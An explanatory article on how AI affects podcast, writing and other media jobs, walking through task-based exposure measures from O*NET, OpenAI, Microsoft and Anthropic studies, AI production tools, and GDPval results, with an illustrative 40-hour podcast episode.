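# Will creative and media jobs survive AI? What the evidence on tasks shows

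## What media jobs consist of, and what it means to automate a task

Generative AI is software that produces text, sound, images or video on request. Systems that work mainly in text are called large language models (LLMs). The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Generative AI can draft articles, transcribe recordings and read scripts aloud, all of which people in the media are paid to do. Podcast producers and reporters therefore have good reason to ask whether their jobs will still exist in a few years.

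Whether creative and media jobs will survive AI has no single answer, because each job consists of many tasks. Someone who produces an interview show picks the subject, finds a guest, reads up on both, writes questions, edits the audio, writes the episode notes and answers listeners' mail. Software that writes the notes in seconds may be no help in persuading a reluctant guest to talk.

Demand has moved in different directions for different kinds of media work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do on the online marketplace Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while postings for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace as a whole. Writing makes up a large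 share of ChatGPT use and video a small one, so clients may be using ChatGPT in place of freelance writers. The comparison cannot prove this, since 20 of the 63 categories of work did not fit the pattern. But a single forecast for "media jobs" would average these trends and be inaccurate for both writers and video editors.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labour economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A **task** is one unit of work within a job, such as editing an interview or writing show notes. Technology takes over particular tasks, and the occupation shrinks, grows or changes as a result.

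*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how automation affects employment. A firm assigns each task either to workers or to capital, which here means machines and software. As AI improves or gets cheaper, the firm moves more tasks from workers to capital, which leaves less work for people. New tasks for people can make up for the loss and may even increase employment. A podcast company that uses software for transcription no longer needs a typist, but it might want someone to check the names in the transcript or cut video clips that nobody had time for before. The theory does not predict which effect is larger.

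Automation rarely takes over every task in an occupation. *The Turing Trap* (2022) reports a study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do all the necessary tasks. In the paper's example, software may read a mammogram better than a radiologist does, but O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 26 other tasks for radiologists, including comforting a worried patient. The study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish the limits of software in 2026. Even if software can't do everything a reporter does, a newspaper can still dismiss a third of its reporters.

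Chin and colleagues use an older economic argument about specialisation to explain why tasks come in bundles. Dividing work among specialists makes each step faster, but somebody then has to coordinate them and pass on what each one knows. An outside editor who was not at the interview, for example, must first find out which answers mattered. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds this trade-off into a model of a firm that chooses where one job ends and the next begins. A broad job requires more skill from the worker, while narrow jobs lose time in hand-offs. When AI does a step and a person only checks the result, the job needs less skill and the worker's idle time during a hand-off costs the firm less, so the firm has less reason to keep the steps together.

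A bundle of tasks is easier to split up when the tasks depend less on each other. Chin and colleagues use a distinction from recent work by Garicano, Li and Wu between weak bundles, where AI can take over one task and leave a narrower human job, and bundles whose tasks stay together because they depend on each other. Transcription is easy to separate from the rest of a podcast because the conversation doesn't depend on who types it up. Research and interviewing are harder to separate, since an interviewer who hasn't read the guest's book may not notice when the guest dodges a question about it.

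### Where media work sits in the official categories

Most research on AI and occupations takes its task lists from O\*NET. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, about 19 per occupation. Many of the lists also include a score of up to 100 for each task's importance to the job.

Podcasting has no category of its own in O\*NET. O\*NET OnLine's *How do they match*, a page that explains why a search term leads to an occupation, lists "Podcast Producer" among 36 alternate titles for Producers and Directors, alongside "Music Video Producer" and "Theater Company Producer". The occupation's tasks are correspondingly general, such as "Arrange financing for productions".

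Podcast hosts belong to another occupation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Announcers and DJs* lists podcasters as a type of broadcast announcer. O\*NET OnLine's *Broadcast Announcers and Radio Disc Jockeys* rates the importance of that occupation's tasks. Reading news flashes and announcing songs and commercials rank highest at 90, while interviewing guests scores 76 and locating them 61. These ratings describe work at a radio station fairly well, but they are a poor guide to hosting an interview podcast.

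Reporters have their own category, and their task list puts more weight on dealing with people. O\*NET OnLine's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* gives 92 to arranging interviews and 91 to maintaining relationships with credible sources. O\*NET OnLine's *Media Programming Directors* covers a fourth occupation, which overlaps with all of these because directors edit tape, conduct interviews, think up programmes and judge them by audience surveys.

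The task lists also go out of date. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Producers & Directors*, the producers' tasks in version 28.2 of the O\*NET database came from job holders in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve quarterly O\*NET updates since 2023 that re-rated, dropped or added tasks. The occupational classification on which O\*NET is based changes more slowly. The current version dates from 2018, and its replacement is due to be used from 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*.

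Job counts based on these categories don't measure the state of podcasting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producers and Directors* reports 181,000 jobs in that occupation in 2025, a fifth of them self-employed, across film, television, theatre, radio and video. Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys held 21,800 jobs, more than half of them at radio stations. If podcast companies let producers go while film studios were hiring, the total for producers and directors might not change.

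Official statistics also miss some self-employed media work. Nguyen (2021) explains in *Are YouTube creators and Twitch streamers included in the monthly jobs report?* that the monthly headline figure for jobs gained or lost covers only people on an employer's payroll. A separate survey of households includes the self-employed, but Eliza Forsythe, a labour economist whom Nguyen interviewed, pointed out that most people on these platforms earn little or nothing from them and probably live on other income. A nurse with a weekend podcast, for example, is counted as a nurse. The wage figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special edition of BLS data for Newspaper Week* (2024) also leave out self-employed freelance journalists.

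Even people who earn their whole living from their own channel are hard to classify by occupation. Tubefilter's *The creator economy is a $250 billion business* (2023) cites a *Washington Post* report in which a Bureau of Labor Statistics official suggested two categories for them, "public relations specialists" and "independent artists, writers and performers".

Counts of reporters also disagree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* gives 49,300 jobs for 2024, while Data USA's *News analysts, reporters, and journalists* gives a workforce of 79,200 for the same year, with a margin of error of about 6,900. Freelancers alone cannot explain the difference, because they already make up 16 percent of the lower figure. Anyone claiming that AI has destroyed a given number of media jobs therefore has to state which count they are using.

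### One episode in 40 hours

Suppose one person produces and hosts an interview podcast and spends 40 hours on each episode. The hours in the table are invented for illustration, and real shows differ widely. For each step, the table also lists the closest task in O\*NET's lists and the occupation that task belongs to.

| Step | Hours | Closest O\*NET task | Occupation in O\*NET |
|---|---|---|---|
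| Choosing topic and guest | 4 | "Select plays, scripts, books, news content, or ideas to be produced" | Producers and Directors |
| Research | 6 | "Study background information to prepare for programs or interviews" | Broadcast Announcers |
| Booking | 2 | "Locate guests to appear on talk or interview shows" | Broadcast Announcers |
| Scripting | 4 | "Write and edit video and scripts for broadcasts" | Broadcast Announcers |
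| The interview | 2 | "Interview show guests about their lives, their work, or topics of current interest" | Broadcast Announcers |
| Editing and mixing | 12 | "Prepare copy and edit tape so that material is ready for broadcasting" | Media Programming Directors |
| Transcript, notes and clips | 4 | "Compile scripts, program notes, and other material related to productions" | Producers and Directors |
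| Promotion and dealing with listeners | 6 | "Develop promotions for current programs and specials" | Media Programming Directors |
| Total | 40 | | |

This person's week spans three official occupations, so a statistic about any one of them describes only part of it. Such mixing is also common outside podcasting. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, announcers at many radio stations do much of the work that editors and broadcast technicians used to do, and multimedia journalists typically record, write and edit their own stories.

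The time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. Editing takes twelve hours of a 40-hour week and the interview takes only two, but the episode can't be made without the interview.

The company can also choose how to divide the steps among workers. It could give all eight to one person, or split the sequence between any two neighbouring steps. There are seven places where it can either split the work or not, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible ways to divide the episode into jobs. (For *n* steps, the formula in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* is 2 to the power *n* − 1.) When AI changes the cost of one step, a different division may become the cheapest.

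No table of tasks like this one captures the whole job. Halfway through the edit, the producer may see that an answer from the end of the conversation should open the episode because it contradicts something found in the research, and that insight doesn't fit in any single row. Lund and colleagues write that a list of tasks cannot capture the "connective tissue" between items, and that judgement, trust and relationships are hard to score outside a particular workplace. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if tasks are a bad description of how people work, most of their own analysis fails. The objection is serious for a job like hosting, but less so for one like transcription, where the list covers nearly all of the work.

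### Exposure, automation and augmentation

**Exposure** is the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, would at least halve the time the task takes with no loss of quality.

Suppose, for illustration, that scripting, editing and the transcript step pass that test. Three of the eight tasks, or 37.5 percent, are exposed. They fill 20 of the 40 hours, so halving the time they take saves 10 hours, a quarter of the week. The producer could make four episodes in the time that three used to take, or the owner of the show could pay for 30 hours rather than 40. Exposure is 37.5 percent in both cases, so it does not show whether a job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them.

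A task is **automated** when AI does it and a person at most checks the result, and **augmented** when a person does it with AI's help. Editing can be automated or augmented. A producer who uploads a recording, gets back a finished mix and listens to it once has automated the edit. A producer who decides on each of the software's suggested cuts is still editing, with AI's help, even if both producers save the same number of hours.

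Usage data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that the share of AI use that counts as automation depends on the setting. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), 57 percent of chatbot conversations counted as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Most of the conversations in which users directed the model to produce something involved writing or other content generation. The later *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) added traffic from the API, which lets a company's software call a model without anyone typing into a chat window. In the API traffic, 77 percent of transcripts showed automation and only 12 percent augmentation, while chat use remained almost evenly split. Part of the gap may come from selection, since companies presumably build software around the tasks that are easiest to delegate. Still, a freelance writer who tries out a chatbot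 may get a misleading idea of how a publisher would use the same model.

The two terms also apply at different levels. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* points out that automating a simple task can strengthen the person who directs the rest of the work. If software took over the transcript, notes and clips entirely, the producer in the example could spend twice as long choosing the next topic and guest, or lose four hours' pay.

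## How exposure to AI is measured, and where media work ranks

To score an occupation's exposure, researchers take its list of tasks and decide what AI can do with each one. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to judge how much time an LLM would save, researchers at Microsoft studied what people did with a chatbot, and Anthropic combined the two kinds of evidence. Writers rank near the top in both the ratings and the chatbot data. Sound technicians, camera operators and producers appear much less exposed, although part of that gap comes from the tools the researchers chose to study.

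### Rating tasks by the time AI could save

Eloundou and colleagues gave each task one of three ratings:

- 1 if an LLM such as ChatGPT could, by itself, at least halve the time the task takes;
- 0.5 if the LLM alone could not, but software built on top of it could;
- 0 if neither would halve the time, or if the quality of the work would suffer.

The middle rating is lower than the top one because someone still has to build and pay for the software. Image generators count as added software, so designing a podcast's cover art can score 0.5 at most. "The same quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The raters had to guess whether this was true. A shop that orders product descriptions probably wouldn't care, but readers of a personal essay might.

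An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' ratings:

exposure = Σ (*w* × *r*)

Here *r* is a task's rating, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues call this average β. They also report a narrow version, α, which counts only tasks rated 1, and a broad version, ζ, which counts tasks rated 0.5 as if they were rated 1.

On β, human raters put writers and authors at 82.5 percent, second to survey researchers, and public relations specialists fourth at 80.6 percent. The average occupation scored about 30 percent. On the narrow version, poets, lyricists and creative writers ranked third at 68.8 percent. Across all occupations, exposure rose with the importance of writing skill and fell with the importance of critical thinking. Reporters need both skills, so they do not necessarily score as high as other writing jobs.

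The table applies the same method to the podcast episode that takes 40 hours to make. The ratings are invented, and each step's weight is its share of the hours.

| Step | Hours | Rating | Hours × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing topic and guest | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Research | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Booking | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scripting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The interview | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing and mixing | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
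| Transcript, notes and clips | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Promotion and dealing with listeners | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | | 24 |

The episode's exposure is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6, but the share of time saved would be smaller. Halving the time spent on the steps rated 1 would save 7 hours, and good tools for booking, editing and promotion would save another 10 if somebody built them.

The episode's score is most sensitive to the ratings of its longest steps, whether or not the show depends on them. If a rater thinks an LLM could halve the editing time without extra software, editing goes from 0.5 to 1 and the episode from 0.6 to 0.75. A rater who doubts that any software could do this without spoiling the show would give editing 0, and the episode would drop to 0.45. Raising the interview from 0 to 1 would add only 0.05, because the interview takes two hours.

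The exposure score also depends on the formula. With the same ratings from the table, the narrow version gives 0.35 and the broad version 0.85. Weighting all eight steps equally, instead of by hours, gives 0.56.

### Disagreement between raters

Eloundou and colleagues had two sets of ratings, one from people and one from GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model. The two sets matched on 65.6 percent of the classifications behind β. They matched on 80.8 percent for the narrow version, but the correlation between them was weaker there, at 0.22 against 0.59 for β. The match rate was high largely because each set marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. Two raters who marked that share of tasks at random would still agree about three-quarters of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had marked.

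People and GPT-4 agreed more closely on the averages for whole occupations than on single tasks, since errors in both directions partly cancel out. But the extremes of the ranking still depended on the rater. On the broad version of the measure, people rated 15 occupations as fully exposed, including writers and authors. GPT-4 rated 86 as fully exposed, including news analysts, reporters and journalists.

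The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models. They knew what LLMs could do, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the group covered few occupations and might misjudge unfamiliar work. For most of the ratings, the contractors did not see which occupation an activity belonged to. A rater who saw only "interview people" might picture filling in a form or talking with a grieving family, and would rate the two differently.

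People and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating the same kinds of task. For some tasks, AI would save time only if several people changed their habits, as in meetings and negotiations. Others involve judgement or empathy that a norm or regulation reserves for people. Booking a guest and interviewing one are close to these cases, so reasonable people would disagree most about the zeros and halves in the podcast table.

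The ratings are also dated. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) explain in *Labor market impacts of AI* that raters had to imagine an LLM that could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew no recent facts. An hour-long interview at an ordinary speaking pace runs to about 9,000 words, so the imagined LLM could not have summarised it alone, although this is a routine request for a chatbot in 2026. Many tasks rated 0.5 in 2023 would probably get a 1 today, so studies that still use the original ratings are likely to understate what is feasible.

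### Measuring what people do with a chatbot

Researchers can measure exposure from records of actual use instead of imagining what a model could do. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample of all conversations. The other half came from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers used these mainly to check whether their measures of success matched users' ratings.

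O\*NET groups its thousands of tasks into 332 broader work activities, which many occupations share. An LLM read each conversation and matched it to these activities twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If a podcast host asks for background on a guest, the host is gathering information and the chatbot is providing it. In 40 percent of conversations, the user and the chatbot had no activity in common. Separating the user's activities from the chatbot's helps show whether AI would assist with a job's activities or perform them.

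Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated three quantities for each activity:

- **Coverage** is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of use and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Completion** is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user wanted, as judged by an LLM.
- **Scope** is the share of conversations in which the chatbot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

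An occupation's **AI applicability score** adds up the results for all its activities:

*a* = Σ (*k* × *c* × *s* × *w*)

In this formula, *k* is coverage, *c* is completion, *s* is scope, and *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation. Suppose an activity accounts for a fifth of a job, the chatbot completes it in 85 percent of conversations, and its scope is at least moderate in 60 percent. The activity then adds 1 × 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.10, to the job's score. If it fell just short of the 0.05 percent threshold, it would add nothing. The researchers calculate one score for the user's side and one for the chatbot's side, which excludes physical tasks, and average the two.

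The size of the scores depends heavily on the threshold, which Tomlinson and colleagues set where it best separated occupations from one another, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that AI can do 40 percent of a job. The ranking is more reliable than the scores because the order of occupations changes little when the threshold moves.

### Where media occupations rank

Media and communication workers average 0.38, the highest score among the 94 occupational groups that Tomlinson and colleagues report. Art and design workers average 0.20, and media equipment workers, such as camera operators and sound technicians, average 0.18. The table gives the scores for individual occupations and their ranks out of 785.

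| Occupation | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.603 | 0.454 | 3 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | 0.745 | 0.841 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 6 |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.383 | 11 |
| Technical writers | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.373 | 13 |
| Editors | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.537 | 0.367 | 16 |
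| Public relations specialists | 0.627 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 18 |

(Multiplying the three averages in a row does not give exactly the score, because the formula multiplies them activity by activity before adding.)

Producers and directors fall outside the top 40, so they score no more than 0.333. The official classification puts them in a group with actors, musicians and athletes, and that group averages 0.16. It also counts film and video editors as media equipment workers rather than as editors. Someone who produces and hosts an interview podcast therefore does work from two occupations, one near the top of the ranking and one well below it.

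The group, which averages 0.38, also contains fewer journalists than its name suggests. It includes interpreters and translators, whose score of 0.492 is the highest of any occupation, and about 275,000 public relations specialists, more than six times the number of reporters.

People often use AI for media activities, but it succeeds at them less often than at other work. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media has the second-highest coverage of 22 broad categories, after computing, but the lowest completion rate, 0.80. Copilot did well at writing and explaining but poorly at generating images, and users gave visual design some of the lowest shares of positive feedback. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the art and design score is probably the most outdated of the media results.

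Media equipment workers also score low because the data, as Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge, contain no AI products built for particular occupations. Audio and video work relies on such products more than writing does. If a sound editor removes background noise with an AI feature in editing software, for example, that use doesn't appear in Copilot's records. The score of 0.18 therefore shows that people rarely used a general chatbot for this work in 2024, which is weaker evidence than it first seems about whether AI can do it.

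The Microsoft scores agree fairly well with the earlier ratings, even though the methods differ. Weighted by employment, the correlation between the scores and the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' human raters considered directly exposed is 0.73. Writers rank high in both, so their position is unlikely to be an accident of one method. However, both methods start from O\*NET, so any mistakes in its task lists could affect both.

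### What the chatbot scores miss

Some of the ranking is hard to believe. Passenger attendants, at 0.376, score above editors. Historians come second overall, and fashion models make the top 40. This is probably because occupations share work activities. When a traveller asks Copilot about a connection or a pupil asks about the French Revolution, the conversation can raise the score of every occupation that involves providing information or explaining events, whoever the user is.

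Announcers may rank high partly because of the same effect, since their official task list gives more weight to reading out news than to interviewing, and chatbots constantly supply information. Their high rank is not evidence that an AI host could hold an audience. Tomlinson and colleagues also warn that O\*NET may lag behind current work.

The classifications are uncertain. When three of the researchers matched 195 conversations to activities by hand, their agreement averaged about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM's agreement with them was about 0.40. Many conversations had no clearly right answer. In a separate test on another set of chatbot conversations, people barely agreed on whether the chatbot had completed the task, scoring 0.25. The LLM's completion judgements do track users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings closely when averaged over an activity, but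 users may be satisfied with work that an editor wouldn't publish.

Tomlinson and colleagues found from chatbot conversations that AI is relatively likely to perform the activities of media occupations rather than assist with them. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that these jobs will disappear, because employment and wages also depend on business decisions and new kinds of work, neither of which appears in chat records. This warning matters more now that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses their scores in its own categories of AI exposure.

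In *AI in the enterprise*, Counts and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to conversations from early 2026 with M365 Copilot, the version of the chatbot that Microsoft sells to organisations. Workplace data reduce one weakness of the 2024 scores, because people using their employer's chatbot are more likely to be doing their jobs. The data would still miss many podcasters and freelance writers, who have no employer to buy the software for them.

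### Adding evidence of use at work

Anthropic introduced a measure in March 2026 that tries to separate work from everything else people do with a chatbot. It is called **observed exposure**. Massenkoff and McCrory start from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and keep the tasks that an LLM could speed up, alone or with added software. They then check whether each of these tasks appears often enough in work-related use of Anthropic's Claude models. A task that passes gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if AI only assists. In outline:

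observed exposure = Σ (*t* × *u*)

where *t* is a task's share of working time and *u* is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for assisted use and 0 if the task is infeasible or hardly ever seen.

Suppose podcasters in practice hand the transcript, notes and clips over to AI entirely, use it as an assistant for research and scripting, and do the rest themselves. The transcript, notes and clips take 4 hours, which count in full. Research and scripting take 10 hours, which count half and so add 5. Observed exposure is then 9 ÷ 40, or about 0.23, for the same episode that scored 0.6 on feasibility.

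Gaps of this size are common. LLMs could speed up 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, according to the 2023 ratings, but Claude covered only 33 percent of it. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons, including limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people spend checking results. For example, a newspaper that forbids its staff to paste unpublished interviews into a chatbot would keep a feasible task out of the data.

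Feasibility still predicts use quite well. About 97 percent of the tasks seen in four earlier sets of Claude data were rated feasible by Eloundou and colleagues. Observed exposure is also modestly linked to official job forecasts, while the ratings alone are not. For every 10 percentage points more observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. A 50-point difference in exposure would therefore correspond to only 3 points less projected growth over the decade, and actual growth may differ from the projections.

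Observed exposure probably understates exposure in writing jobs because its usage data come only from Claude. A copywriter who works in ChatGPT all day adds nothing to the measure. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that Claude's users do a lot of programming, while writing makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent.

### How much media use is media work

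Simple counts of AI use exaggerate its role in media jobs. In Anthropic's first Economic Index, from 2025, tasks from arts and media occupations made up 10.3 percent of Claude conversations. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media employ about 1.4 percent of US workers, based on employment figures in the Microsoft study. Professionals could explain that difference only if they used Claude far more than everyone else. A simpler explanation is that many people use it to write stories for fun.

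The mid-2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index supports that explanation. It sorts conversations by what they produced and whether they were for work, study or personal use. More than 80 percent of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, mainly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Only 13 percent were for work, mostly short video scripts, screenplays and speeches. By contrast, 81 percent of the conversations that produced blog posts and articles were for work, as were 80 percent of those that produced marketing content. Heavy use of AI for fiction is therefore poor evidence that novelists are losing work to it, but its use for articles and marketing copy overlaps much more with what writers sell.

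How people delegate also depends on the product they use. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which was designed for programming and works more independently, the median session with the same output contained a single human instruction. The requests were similar. If more writers moved to Claude Code, a score that gives half weight to assistance and full weight to automation could therefore rise for writers without any change in what the models can write.

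Anthropic also asked users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked survey answers from about 9,700 of them to their Claude use. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the theoretical ratings. They may have been higher than observed exposure partly because the survey reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do. The sample was also far from typical in other ways. For example, about 30 percent were computing and mathematical workers.

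People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation, and the experienced ones were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. Experienced workers may know their jobs better or may be defending them, but either way a junior producer and a veteran could give the same show quite different scores.

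Other evidence also suggests that personal contact limits exposure. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or LLMs could do tasks that fill about 80 percent of US working time, and that the rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. The zero for interviewing in the podcast example fits that pattern, though an LLM can research the guest because that doesn't require meeting anyone.

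### What media workers want AI to do

Exposure scores don't measure which tasks workers want to automate. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from 104 occupations. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate tasks they did, and AI experts separately assessed whether current systems could do them. Workers favoured automating 46 percent of the tasks across all occupations, compared with 17 percent in arts, design and media.

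Some of the occupations to which chatbots seem most applicable in the Microsoft ranking are ones whose workers least want automation. This may be partly because they enjoy the work. Screenwriters take the job to write scripts, which a manager who needs a training video would see as a chore. However, the 17 percent figure covers a whole sector, and an illustrator's answers are a poor guide to what a podcast producer thinks about automating transcription.

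Workers' reluctance to use AI can slow its adoption where they choose their own tools. A self-employed podcaster can keep writing every script without AI if the show earns enough money. A freelance copywriter has less control, because a client who wants cheaper text can use a chatbot instead.

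## Recording, editing and packaging: the production tasks

In the example podcast episode, which takes 40 hours to make, editing and mixing take twelve hours, and the transcript, notes and clips take another four. AI software can now do much of this work, and is most useful for narrow jobs whose results a producer can check quickly, such as removing a hum. The best AI system in a July 2026 ranking matched professionals on about one in six whole freelance projects. People still have to check the software's output, which uses up some of the time saved.

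### How the tools work

Transcription software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A model trained on many hours of transcribed speech then predicts the most likely words. Many programs also mark when each word starts and ends and who spoke it. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (*s* + *d* + *i*) ÷ *n*

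Here *s* is the number of words the software got wrong, *d* the number it left out, *i* the number it added, and *n* the number of words in the recording. At an error rate of 3 percent, the transcript of an hour-long, 9,000-word interview would contain 270 errors. Most would do no harm, but the measure counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "um". Unusual names, unfamiliar accents and people talking over each other cause many of the errors. Some models also insert fluent sentences where the recording is silent, and an editor who reads the transcript without listening may not notice them.

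Word timings let a producer edit sound by editing text. In a program such as Descript, when the producer deletes a sentence from the transcript, the software cuts the matching audio and smooths the join. It can also remove every "um" and long pause at once. Someone still has to listen, because a pause before a difficult answer may be the best moment in the interview, and a cut that reads well in the transcript can sound abrupt or distort what the guest said.

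Developers build noise-removal models by adding traffic, hum or echo to clean recordings and training the models to recover the originals. Some models only turn down whatever they classify as noise. Others generate the speech again, which can make an interview recorded in a busy café usable but may also alter a consonant or make the guest sound like someone else.

Text-to-speech models turn written text into speech, including its rhythm and pitch. To clone a person's voice, the software analyses a recording, sometimes less than a minute long, and generates new speech with the same characteristics. A host who gave the wrong date can then type the correction instead of recording it again. Synthetic voices still mispronounce some names and stress the wrong word. A clone can also make a guest appear to say something they never said, so a show needs rules about whose voice it may alter.

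Automatic dubbing combines several of these tools. The software transcribes the speech, translates it and has a cloned voice read the translation. If a German translation is longer than the English original, the software has to shorten it or speed up the voice. Some video products also adjust the speaker's lips. A transcription mistake carries through to the dubbed version, where a producer who doesn't speak German can't catch it.

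An LLM drafts the show notes from the transcript, including a summary and chapter titles. It can also choose passages for short clips, which other software then cuts, captions and crops for phones. Anyone who was at the interview can check the notes in a few minutes. Choosing clips from a transcript is harder, because a joke that depends on the guest's delivery may look dull on the page.

### What professionals hand over

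Video professionals divide the work in a similar way. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) interviewed more than 20 California creative workers in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software development between late 2025 and early 2026. None described AI as having replaced an entire role.

In post-production, AI was most reliable at laborious tasks with a clear result. These included rotoscoping (tracing a moving figure to separate it from the background), logging footage, adjusting the length of music, enlarging images and removing wires from a shot, where an editor can see at a glance whether the wire is gone. AI usually did worse at tasks that called for style or judgement, and one art director described its output as "watered down" and "generic". Another interviewee, an editor, used AI for transcription and logging but made all the decisions about the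 story.

Otis College uses the term "automation tax" for the time people spend reviewing and correcting AI's work. The owner of a visual effects company described a prominent television production on which 15 artists fixed AI output, which cost more than doing the work the traditional way. This is weak evidence about how often supervision wipes out the savings, because it is one person's account and the owner sells work that AI might replace. It does show how paying artists to correct the output could cost a studio more than it saves, even when the software produces images almost for free.

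Employers may also underestimate how much time AI saves. One video editor admitted to keeping quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable. If others do the same, a studio that asks its staff about time saved will get too low an estimate.

The Otis report argues that better models will still need supervision, because models produce what is common in their training data and a director wants something specific. It also expects the automation tax to keep falling. Both could be true if each piece of AI work still needs checking but takes less time to correct.

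### GDPval: AI against experienced professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI built to measure how often AI's work is as good as a professional's, which interviews cannot do. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task included a request, a finished piece of work and, often, reference files. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with AI's version, with neither labelled. The test covers five media occupations: editors, film and video editors, audio and video technicians, producers and directors, and reporters (grouped with news analysts).

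In the first results, from autumn 2025, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Its results varied widely across media occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude matched or outpaced editors on tasks that make up much of their work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported a rate of 17 percent for film and video editors and 2 percent for audio and video technicians, the lowest of all.

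The 2 percent figure is weak evidence of how well AI can mix sound. Claude Opus 4.1 did not accept audio or video files directly, which put it at a disadvantage on any task that required listening to a recording. The subset is also tiny, with five tasks per occupation and nine comparisons of each model's work per task, so 2 percent is about one favourable verdict in 45.

Overall scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had beaten or tied with professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 update of *GDPval* puts the top model at roughly 74 percent. Neither figure is broken down by occupation. Audio and video technicians are one of the 44 occupations and account for about 2 percent of the tasks, so the overall score could have reached 74 percent without any progress on their tasks.

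### How much time is left after checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens if an expert tries AI first, checks the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

*t* = *m* + *r* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

In this formula, *m* is the time the model takes, *r* is the time needed to check its work, *w* is the share of its attempts that are good enough, and *h* is the time the expert would need without AI. In the public subset, experts took 404 minutes per task on average, and checking AI's version took 109 minutes. The table compares the models' speed with that of an expert working alone.

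| Model | Good enough | Speed without checking | Speed with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert who used it this way would have finished only 12 percent faster. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer.

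The same formula applies to the podcast edit that takes twelve hours by hand. If the software needs almost no time and the producer takes three hours to check its version, trying AI first saves time only when more than a quarter of its edits are good enough. The expected time is 10.2 hours if 40 percent are good enough, and almost 15 hours if only 2 percent are.

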